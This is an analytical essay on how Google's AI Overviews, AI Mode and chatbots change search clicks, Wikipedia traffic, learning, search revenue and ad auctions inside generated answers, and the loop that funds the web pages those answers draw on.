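Most earlier figures come from comparing searches with and without an Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzes a month of browsing by 900 members of a Pew Research Center panel in early 2025. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to those without one. Google said that Pew's method was flawed and its queries unrepresentative. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs estimated that Overviews reduced clicks on the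 top-ranked page by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026.

Google's objection is reasonable in principle. If Overviews appear mostly on simple questions, people might click less on those searches even without an Overview. In the experiment, though, the searches themselves differed little. When the extension hid the Overviews, people made 0.61 clicks per search on those that would have had one and 0.66 on the rest. Among people who saw Google as usual, the figures were 0.38 with an Overview and 0.63 without, a difference of 40%, almost the same as the fall the experiment found. Comparing searches with and without Overviews would have been nearly right for these users in early 2026. It may have been less accurate in Pew's data, where only 18% of searches had an Overview.

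Zero-click figures need a similar correction, because Overviews do not cause all searches that end without a click. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by SparkToro, a marketing research company, in which up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to another website. In the experiment, half of all searches led to no organic click even with Overviews hidden, partly because people often search again with different words.

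People sometimes find what they need on the results page and leave without clicking, which researchers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither a click nor its absence always means success. It proposes estimating which searches succeeded with a model trained on whole search sessions that people have reviewed. In 12 randomized experiments, the direction of the model's estimates matched the expected result, which the paper treats as initial evidence. Most measures would still count a search as successful if someone read a wrong answer, such as that a weedkiller is safe for bees, and closed the page.

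Website owners have had little data of their own on clicks from generated answers. According to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026), Google began showing them in December 2026 how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and from AI Mode. This will help them see which pages attract visits from generated answers, but not how many people would have visited without those answers.

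### What happened to Wikipedia

Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, therefore compared visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages before and after May 2024, including about 500,000 pairs of English and German articles.

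| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Traffic to English articles fell by 15.7%, but traffic to German articles also fell, by 10.8%, so Overviews cannot explain the whole English decline. English articles got about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have if their traffic had followed the German trend (0.843/0.892 = 0.945). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's statistical model gives a similar estimate, a loss of 5.45%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 8%. Comparing English with French articles gives a loss of 4.82%. Papers that cite earlier drafts give Wikipedia's loss as about 15%, but the figures here come from the October 2026 version.

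The method assumes that English and German traffic would have changed in the same proportion without Overviews. The two moved closely together before May 2024, and a test that treated March as the starting date found no effect. The result is still fairly sensitive to this assumption, and remains statistically clear only if any divergence unrelated to Overviews after May was at most about 40% as large as the biggest one before. A comparison with Japanese articles, which ends before Google brought Overviews to Japan in August 2024, gives a much larger loss of 16.5%. The researchers treat this only as evidence that traffic fell, not of how much, because the Japanese edition has a different audience and the period was short. English Wikipedia seems to have lost some search traffic, probably around 5%, though the exact number depends on the comparison.

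English Wikipedia lost roughly 100 million visits a month, a drop of about 5%. This does not count the other articles those visitors would have opened through links within Wikipedia.

The smaller loss at Wikipedia does not contradict the 38% or 40% in the experiment, because the two studies measured different traffic. Agarwal and Sen measured the effect on searches that had an Overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect on all search traffic to English Wikipedia, including readers in countries without Overviews, searches without an Overview, and people who used other search engines. If all of the loss came from the 40% of traffic that is American, that part fell by about 13%. Overviews that cut clicks by 40% would produce that loss if they appeared on about a third of the American searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. Nobody has published that share for 2024,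 but a third is plausible for an encyclopedia, which mostly answers factual questions.

Some sources may even gain from Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit after its communities began to appear in Overviews. Reddit is one of the sources that Overviews cite most, and people often go there to join a discussion, which an answer cannot replace. Wikipedia is also cited often but still lost visits, so frequent citation alone does not guarantee a gain.

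A site can also put generated answers above its own search results, which keeps readers on the site. In late 2024 *The Washington Post* showed such answers, with links to up to five of its articles, to about 11,000 randomly chosen readers, while about 27,000 others saw ordinary results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers spread readers' collective attention more widely. Google's Overviews may not have that effect, because the Post's answers drew on and linked to only the newspaper's own articles.

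### How far people have moved to chatbots and AI Mode

In February 2024 the research company Gartner predicted that search engine volume would fall 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. The available figures suggest this did not happen. Graphite's *Five Percent* found that use of search engines, including Google, had not fallen. Combined use of search engines and chatbot search grew 26% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, and 16% in the United States. ChatGPT accounted for 20% of search-related traffic worldwide and 12% in the United States.

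If total usage rose to 1.26 times its 2024 level and ChatGPT had a fifth of it, the other four-fifths came to 1.01 times the 2024 total, so search engine use at least held steady. Gartner correctly predicted that chatbots would take a large share of people's questions, but it wrongly assumed that most of those questions would come out of existing search rather than add to it. Alphabet's own reports of growing queries are consistent with this.

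Graphite's 20% is uncertain because it depends on which chatbot conversations count as search. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated report on AI usage that stopped comparing AI with search engines in November 2026 because the comparison could no longer be made reliably. The updated report also found that visits from AI systems to websites had grown but were still a small share of traffic. Questions to chatbots therefore seldom lead to website visits.

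People are using chatbots more to look things up. Seer Interactive's *What's The Impact of Google's AI Changes on Holiday Shopping?* cites an OpenAI study in which information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use in the year to July 2025. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports figures from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, showing that visits to generative AI sites rose 70% in a year, to an average of 9.5 billion a month between June 2025 and May 2026, but that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google.

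The 95% is weaker evidence for Google than it seems, because people can keep using Google while searching and clicking less, as Southern (2026) explains in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. Someone who used to search Google ten times a day and now does so twice a week still counts as a Google user. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which people who took up chatbots then searched less and visited fewer small websites. Total search volume can still grow if other people search more or ask new kinds of questions. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, link chatbot use to more exploration by individual users and to a change in which sites get attention. Such studies compare people who chose to adopt chatbots with people who did not, so they cannot fully separate the chatbot's effect from the habits of the people who choose one.

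Google has been moving its users towards conversation too. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Overviews drove the growth in AI Mode usage, so it partly reflects Google's invitations to continue there.

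So far, AI Mode has probably taken far fewer clicks from websites than Overviews have. If the experiment's rates held generally, moving 6.8% of searches from ordinary results to AI Mode would cut organic clicks by about 2%, and moving half of all searches would cut them by about 16%. These estimates are rough, because people who choose AI Mode may ask the kinds of questions that led to few clicks anyway.

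### Speed and mistakes

The survey in the hiding experiment could not show whether generated answers save time or help people decide well, but smaller experiments have measured both. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave 90 Americans five tasks in choosing a delivery vehicle, each asking which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary search engine built on Bing or a tool that used GPT-3.5 to answer without looking up pages. For the last task, the researchers included a vehicle whose cargo space the model usually got wrong.

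| Measure | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, four routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People who used the model finished in half the time and did about equally well on the routine tasks. On the last task, about half of them chose the wrong vehicle. The model had reported the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large SUV seem to have very little room. Nobody who saw the wrong number looked it up again, and of the 30 people who asked only one question, 23 got a wrong answer and based their choice on it. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, so people did not notice the mistakes.

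Current systems look up pages and would make this mistake much less often. But people may be just as ready to accept a plausible answer as before, and this matters more as errors become rarer, because people then have less reason to check. The ranked list did better on the last task because its pages listed the right figure.

Spatharioti and colleagues also tested a way of alerting people to doubtful answers. They repeated the task with 120 other people and GPT-3, and colored a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. In the hard task, 26% of people chose the right vehicle without colors and between 53% and 58% did with them, mostly because those who saw the colors asked again. Unlike a filter that withholds doubtful answers, coloring leaves the check to the user. It worked here because the researchers chose a case in which the model's wrong answers had low probability.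 It would not help with a mistake that a model makes confidently, and one version would have shown such a mistake in a reassuring green.

### What people learn

Shah and Bender worried that people who read answers instead of comparing sources would learn less. The evidence is mixed, but the largest set of experiments supports their concern. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a model's summary or a web search. Those who used summaries tended to develop shallower knowledge.

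Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people judged it without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the judges found advice written after using a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice written after a web search, and were less willing to follow it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes two limits of the research. The first experiments used made-up situations, such as advising a friend, though later ones got the same result with topics that mattered to the participants. Participants also received the same pay however good their advice was, so people with more at stake might have made more effort with either tool.

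In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people research a debated topic, such as whether schools should require uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. The researchers had predicted in a preregistration that chatbot users would find fewer new arguments and reason less critically about them, but they found no significant difference in either. People's existing attitudes and their willingness to admit they might be wrong seemed to matter more. A small difference could easily go unnoticed in a sample this size, and most adults have probably already heard the main arguments about school uniforms.

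Chatbot users also spent longer on the task than search users, whereas they had spent less time choosing SUVs. Choosing a vehicle has an obvious end, while a debate does not, and a chatbot makes it easy to keep asking questions. The extra time might explain why the chatbot users learned as much as the search users. If summaries lead to shallow knowledge because people put in less effort, spending longer may make up for it.

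*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google on a knowledge test about nutrition. People who had used ChatGPT scored lower, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.069). The reported numbers fit a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14, so the overall result is weak. The Google group did significantly better on two questions that required applying or judging what they had learned, one about reading a nutrition label. The researchers found this by checking the questions one by one, which makes a chance result more likely.

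A fact-checking experiment with 961 people gives stronger support to searching for oneself. *Althea* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps people judge whether claims are true. Participants used one of two versions of the chatbot, searched for themselves or had no help, and many returned for a second session. In that session, those who had searched for themselves were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 58.3% for the chatbot groups and 49.3% for the group without help. The chatbot groups were the most confident in the first session, but by the second their confidence had fallen to about that of the group without help.

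Only 45.8% of the people who searched for themselves came back, compared with 70.6% and 74.5% of the chatbot groups, and those who came back were probably the most motivated. If everyone who dropped out had scored 49.3%, like the people without help, the self-searchers would have averaged 62% and the chatbot groups 55% and 56%. Dropout could therefore explain most of the self-searchers' advantage, but under this assumption not all of it.

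## Whether generated answers can pay for themselves

Google loses nothing directly when someone skips an unpaid link, because the site behind it never paid for the visit. It does lose money if people click fewer ads, or if computing an answer costs more than the ads around it bring in. The profit on a query is roughly

margin = ad revenue − payments to partners − cost of computing the result

Generated answers could lower a search engine's ad revenue and raise its computing costs. In 2023 people worried mostly about computing costs, but model prices have since fallen sharply, and revenue is now the harder problem.

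### Five cents a search

Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $63.35 billion from "Google Search and other" in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In March 2025 Google said it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or 1.25 trillion a quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about 5.1 cents per search.

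That figure is probably too high, because the revenue line covers more than search and the number of searches has grown since March 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing counts ad clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play together with those on results pages. The figure would be 4.2 cents with six trillion searches a year and 3.6 cents with seven trillion.

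The figure is also an average over queries that earn very different amounts. One click on a weedkiller ad may bring in several dollars, while a search for the height of Mount Fuji usually earns nothing.

Google also has to pay for some of its traffic. It pays Apple an estimated $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari (Silverio, 2026, *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*). Its payments for traffic totaled $16.4 billion in the third quarter (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). That is 1.3 cents a search, though some of the money goes to websites that show Google's ads and is unrelated to search. Google is left with about four cents a search for computers, staff and profit.

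### What an answer costs to compute

In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Reuters also cited an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent. Together these figures imply a cost of about two cents per answer, which would have taken a large part of Google's margin. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a much lower cost, 0.36 cents per ChatGPT query, but calculated that giving every Google search such an answer would still cost $36 billion a year. It assumed about ten trillion searches a year, twice the number Google later gave.

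Prices have fallen sharply since then. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to a car whose price drops from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

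In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score in mid-2026 for 0.04 cents a question.

How fast costs fall depends a lot on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price people pay. A company that moves to a better model every few months may see its bill fall slowly or not at all. Google has cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Journal.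 At Epoch AI's rate, costs would have fallen 47% in a single quarter. Google may have spent part of the saving on better answers, although the two figures measure different things.

No search company publishes the cost of one generated answer, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. The calculation assumes that each search costs 0.2 cents, Morgan Stanley's old figure, and that each model step (writing a draft, scoring a draft or checking one claim) costs 0.04 cents, the price of Luna's test question. The table uses five searches for query fan-out, 13 claims (the average in the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied) and 64 drafts (the number WebGPT wrote before picking one).

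| What the system does | Cost now | Cost if model prices fall another 13-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ranked results only | 0.20 cents | 0.20 cents |
| Closed-book answer, one draft | 0.04 cents | 0.003 cents |
| One search, one draft | 0.24 cents | 0.20 cents |
| Five searches, one draft | 1.04 cents | 1.00 cents |
| Five searches, one draft, 13 claims checked | 1.56 cents | 1.04 cents |
| Five searches, 64 drafts, each scored | 6.12 cents | 1.39 cents |

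The most elaborate version costs more than an average Google search earns. Reasoning can also push the cost of an answer above that amount. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and the company pays for every token. On a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so nearly everything o3 wrote for its 30 cents was reasoning. If reasoning made each model step ten times as expensive, the version with 13 checked claims would cost 6.6 cents.

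The assumptions are crude, and 0.04 cents could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the model has to read several web pages to write a search answer, but not to answer a test question. It may be too high because the price includes the seller's profit, Google's FastSearch is cheaper to run than a full search, and Google can reuse an answer when thousands of people ask the same thing.

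For the simpler versions, searches account for most of the cost, and they do not get 13 times cheaper every year. That matters more to companies without their own search index. When Anthropic began offering web search to developers in May 2025, it charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. At that price, five searches would cost as much as Google earns on an average query.

Google can probably afford to generate answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 42% of searches brought up an Overview. Adding a one-cent answer to 42% of five trillion searches would cost $21 billion a year, about 8% of search revenue. The main exception is searches that earn nothing, because revenue from other searches has to cover the cost of answering them.

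### Google's third quarter of 2026

Search Engine Journal has collected Alphabet's search revenue by quarter, and the third quarter of 2026 completes the series:

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
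| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% |

Google's revenue growth sped up for a year while AI Overviews and AI Mode spread, then fell by five percentage points in one quarter. Yet Pichai announced that queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. On the October 28 investor call, an analyst asked why revenue growth was slowing when query growth was not.

According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026), Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave three reasons: currency movements, changes in advertisers' spending, and AI Mode, which earns less from its queries than ordinary search. He did not say how much less. He added that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", meaning people would not otherwise have made them on Google, and that many come early in a purchase, while people are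 still deciding what to buy.

Alphabet's filing shows that the slowdown was in the number of ad clicks. Clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks had risen 11% and the price the same 4%. If queries grew by, say, 15%, ad clicks per query fell by about 6%, but Pichai did not give the actual growth in queries.

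AI Mode alone is unlikely to explain most of this five-point drop in one quarter. It made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data. If Schindler is right that most of those are extra, at most 3.4% of searches replaced ordinary ones. Even if those had earned nothing, search revenue would be only about 3.5% lower than without AI Mode, and that effect has built up since Google opened AI Mode to all American users in May 2025. The loss could be larger if the searches it replaced were worth more than average.

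Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company went public in 2004 (Rijo 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Investors had reasons to sell other than AI Mode, though some commentators took the fall as a verdict on it. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3.01, and losses on investments in other companies explain only 55 cents of the 89-cent shortfall (Huamani 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Alphabet also spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other equipment in the quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and paid out $9.1 billion more than it took in. Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) attributes most of the fall to worries about this spending. Much of the spending is for Google's cloud customers, whose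 payments doubled, so it doesn't measure the cost of search answers.

Google does not seem to be retreating from AI Mode. Rijo found that headlines about Google removing the AI Mode button were based on one user's screenshot. In the same week, Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries. It is also introducing ads in the United States that can appear partway through a long conversation.

Ordinary results pages may be making up for some of the weakness. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) reports SEO consultant Aleyda Solis's analysis of Similarweb's figures for four kinds of American searches. Between January 2025 and January 2026, paid listings' share of clicks on headphone searches rose from 16% to 36%, while organic results' share fell from 73% to 50%. For jeans, the paid share rose from 18% to 34%.

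Ads' share of clicks would rise somewhat even with no new ad clicks, because people click less on everything else. But this could explain the headphone figures only if clicks on organic results had fallen by about 70%, far more than the 38% drop that Overviews caused in the experiment. People are therefore probably clicking more ads on product searches. Since showing or hiding Overviews made no difference to ad clicks in that experiment, the likelier cause is that Google now shows more ads, or more prominent ones.

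### Ads and subscriptions in chatbots

OpenAI has no results page to fill with ads, so it began showing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that its ad business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. By the time The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* appeared, the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

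In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the annualized revenue from ChatGPT ads at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The higher figure came just after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized figure scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so a good week can inflate it.

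The lower figure is a better guide. In July 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 900 billion a year. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in roughly 0.2 cents a message, and probably less, since more people use ChatGPT now. That is under a twentieth of what Google earns per search. In the table above, it would roughly cover the cost of an answer with one search and one draft, but not one with five searches.

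The comparison overstates Google's advantage a little, because many messages to ChatGPT ask for code or a rewritten email, and one shopping conversation may take ten messages where Google would count two searches. Still, some of the gap comes from advertisers' choices. PYMNTS's *How Google Dodged the AI Search Collapse* argues that chatbots launched without ways to target ads or measure whether they led to sales, so advertisers and the most valuable shopping queries stayed with Google. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies were writing on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads. The fast growth in the number of advertisers shows that many are willing to try the ads, but whether they keep buying depends on sales that OpenAI has only begun to measure.

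Subscriptions can pay for much more expensive answers. ChatGPT Plus launched at $20 a month in 2023. At the 1.04 cents assumed above for five searches and a draft, $20 covers about 1,900 answers, or more than 60 a day. Google would earn $20 from about 400 average searches. The people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who saw Google as usual made 98 searches in two weeks, or around 210 a month. At the worldwide average, Google would earn about half the price of a subscription from each of them.

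But most people do not subscribe. If one user in 20 paid $20 a month, revenue would average $1 per user, about a tenth of what those 210 searches would bring Google. Subscribers also tend to be the heaviest users, and because they pay nothing extra for more questions, the company has a reason to ration its most expensive answers. With ads, the company has the opposite incentive, because each question is another chance to show one.

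A company without a search business, such as OpenAI, can replace a results page with an answer without losing ad revenue from search. But it also has no second business to fund it while it learns. The business professor Tom Davenport, quoted in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), thinks Google is much better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic because it earns $63 billion a quarter from search. OpenAI's ads, at $2 billion a year, bring in less than 1% of Google's search revenue. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, most of it from other products.

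### Selling ads inside the text

The ads in ChatGPT are separate from the answer. When OpenAI announced them in January 2026, it promised to label them and to keep them from influencing what the model writes. Working ads into the answer might be more profitable, but it would require a way to decide whose ads to include and how much to charge for them.

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues proposed one method in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). They treat ads as documents that the system can look up, as it looks up web pages in retrieval-augmented generation. For an answer about weeds in a lawn it would work like this:

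1. The system divides the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and runs a separate auction for each one.
2. Before the model writes a paragraph, a retriever gives every ad a relevance score, based on the question and the text so far.
3. The system multiplies each advertiser's bid for a click by the ad's relevance, and then by a random factor that it draws separately for each advertiser.
4. The ad with the highest product wins. The system adds its text to the model's input, and the model writes a paragraph that includes the ad and a link.
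5. If the user clicks the link, the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors.

The random factors come from a distribution chosen so that each ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid times its relevance:

chance of ad i = (bᵢ × qᵢ) / (b₁q₁ + b₂q₂ + … + bₙqₙ)

where b is the bid and q the relevance. Suppose three companies compete for one paragraph:

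| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Chance of winning | Random factor this time | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller maker | $3 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Lawn service | $5 | 0.20 | 33% | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Car insurer | $10 | 0.05 | 17% | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The lawn service wins this time. It had to beat a score of 1.20, which a bid of $3 would have matched, given its relevance of 0.20 and factor of 2.0. So it pays $3 a click instead of $5.

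This price rule gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If the lawn service bids less than $5, it pays the same whenever it wins, but it may lose auctions it would have profited from. If it bids more, the price is above $5 in the extra auctions it wins.

An ordinary search auction has no random factor, so the weedkiller maker would win every time. The randomness gives smaller advertisers a share and keeps a long answer from repeating one ad. But it also puts the car insurer in one out of six paragraphs about lawns, simply because the insurer bids high. A minimum relevance score would keep the insurer out but would reduce revenue somewhat.

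Hajiaghayi and colleagues also tested a version that picks several ads together for one longer piece of text. The text stayed closer to what the model would have written without ads, but the company running the auction earned less than when it sold each segment separately.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, by Duetting and colleagues at Google, proposes a more radical scheme in which each advertiser supplies its own language model and the bids decide how much influence each model has over the next token. Suppose the weedkiller maker bids $2 and its model gives "spray" a probability of 0.7 as the next word, while the lawn service bids $1 and its model gives it 0.1. In the simplest version, the system averages the two probabilities, weighted by the bids, so "spray" gets (2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or 0.5. Every word is then partly an ad, so no label could separate the advertising from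 the rest of the answer.

Even with Hajiaghayi's method, a label on the sold paragraph would not disclose all of the ad's influence, because the model writes later paragraphs with the ad in its context. If paragraph two recommends a weedkiller, the model may be less likely to mention in paragraph four that boiling water also kills weeds and is free. No advertiser paid for that omission, but it would affect even readers who skipped the labeled paragraph.

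An answer filter that checks claims against their cited sources would not help much either, because it will pass a claim such as "kills dandelions in 24 hours" if the cited source is the advertiser's own page.

Readers may not notice ads in generated answers. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Michigan, Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that wove personalized product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the ads, and even preferred answers with hidden ads to answers without them. This weakens the hope that people will punish companies for slanted answers by leaving, since they would have to notice the slant first. A company that keeps a promise like OpenAI's gives up money it could have made without its users noticing. In a ranked list, the advertiser's name and address are on a separate line, so a wary reader can at least skip the ad.

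Chatbot companies have a commercial reason to keep ads separate from answers. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and lawsuits because they think the answers are meant to help them. If a newspaper revealed that a chatbot was steering patients towards a sponsor's drug, the company could lose subscribers, and OpenAI currently earns far more from subscriptions than from ads. The incentive to keep ads separate weakens as ads make up a larger share of revenue.

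### Whether an incumbent must eat its own business

Chirag Shah, who made the case for ranked lists with Bender, told Marketplace that Google is eating into its own search business but has no choice, because a competitor would otherwise do it. Companies with a profitable old product often face this dilemma when a new one could take its sales.

Google's position is less stark, because AI Overviews and AI Mode affect its revenue differently. An Overview appears on a page that still carries ads, and in the experiment people clicked those ads as often with an Overview as without one. Google also shows Overviews far less often on shopping searches, where ads are worth most, than on explanatory questions. It can therefore offer Overviews without visibly losing ad revenue, though they take clicks from other websites.

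AI Mode removes the results page, and here the dilemma may be real. Whether it costs Google money depends on two numbers. Let k be what an AI Mode query earns as a fraction of an ordinary search, and let i be the share of AI Mode queries that Google would not otherwise have had, either because nobody would have asked or because a rival would have answered. Every AI Mode query brings in k, and the share 1 − i also costs Google an ordinary search worth 1. So AI Mode adds revenue if

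k + i > 1

If 70% of AI Mode queries are extra, AI Mode pays for itself as long as each query earns at least 30% as much as an ordinary search. Computing costs raise that threshold. The table assumes that an ordinary search earns five cents and costs 0.2 cents, and that an AI Mode answer costs 1.04 cents.

| Share of AI Mode queries that are extra (i) | Lowest k that pays, ignoring computing | Lowest k that pays, with computing |
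|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |

Google has disclosed neither number. Schindler's "majority" means only that i is above 50%, and Google has not explained how it counts an extra query. Some extra queries may come from people who would otherwise have used ChatGPT, and others from people who would otherwise not have asked. Both count as gains here, but only the first kind supports Shah's claim that somebody else would have taken the user.

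Schindler's explanation can be read in two ways. An extra query can't reduce total revenue, however little it earns, so if AI Mode slowed revenue growth, it must have replaced some searches that earned more. But the analyst had asked why revenue was growing more slowly than queries, and many extra low-earning queries would cause that without any loss of revenue. Google's published figures fit both readings.

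There is no direct evidence for the other half of the dilemma, that Google would lose its users if it refused to offer generated answers, because Google never refused. Some indirect evidence supports it. Silverio concludes that AI has enlarged the market for search and shrunk Google's share of it. In May 2025 the Apple executive Eddy Cue reported that searches in Safari had declined as people turned to AI, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 7%. But nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google, and its search use has held up. Google's users have had AI Overviews since 2024, so we can't tell how many would have stayed for the links alone.

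Davenport considers the market's reaction overdone, since Google has always been good at making money from new features. The best precedent is the move to smartphones. The average price of a click on Google's ads fell for several years after 2011 as searches moved to phones, where ads sold for less, but search revenue kept rising because people searched much more. Google still showed ads above a list of results on phones, however, and advertisers eventually learned what a click on a small screen was worth. In AI Mode, Google has to find out what an ad in the middle of a conversation is worth, and whether people will still trust the conversation once it includes ads.

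## Who pays for the pages that answers are built from

A ranked list sends visitors to the pages on it, and many of those pages live on the visits. A generated answer uses the same pages and sends far fewer visitors. Many publishers, and some researchers, expect this to spoil the answers too in the end. They reason as follows:

1. Answers need fresh pages, because a model cannot know about last month's weedkiller ban unless it can look it up.
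2. Visits pay for many of those pages, mainly through advertising.
3. Answers reduce visits.
4. Publishers who earn less write fewer new pages.
5. Answers get worse because they have less to draw on.

The claims about fresh pages, advertising and visits have good support. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots did far worse on recent news without web search. Xu and colleagues point out that advertising is the main source of income for online publishers, and Overviews take more than a third of the clicks on searches where they appear. Whether fewer pages and worse answers will follow is much less certain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the same loop in their study of Wikipedia, but measured only the lost traffic, not how writers respond to it.

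### How a useful service can leave everyone worse off

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models the loop mathematically. Braess's paradox comes from traffic planning, where a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because each driver picks the route that looks quickest.

In the model, people can ask their questions on a generative service or on a forum where users answer each other. In each round, they choose based on how useful each option was in the previous round. The service gets worse each round unless the company pays to retrain it, while the forum gets better as more people use it.

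In Taitler and Ben-Porat's example, the service is worth 3 to each user just after training and loses half its value every round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. The paradox is easiest to see if everyone starts on the service and always picks whichever option was better last time:

| Round | Value of the service | Value of the empty forum | Total so far per user | Total with only the forum |
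|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.91 | 6 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 20 |

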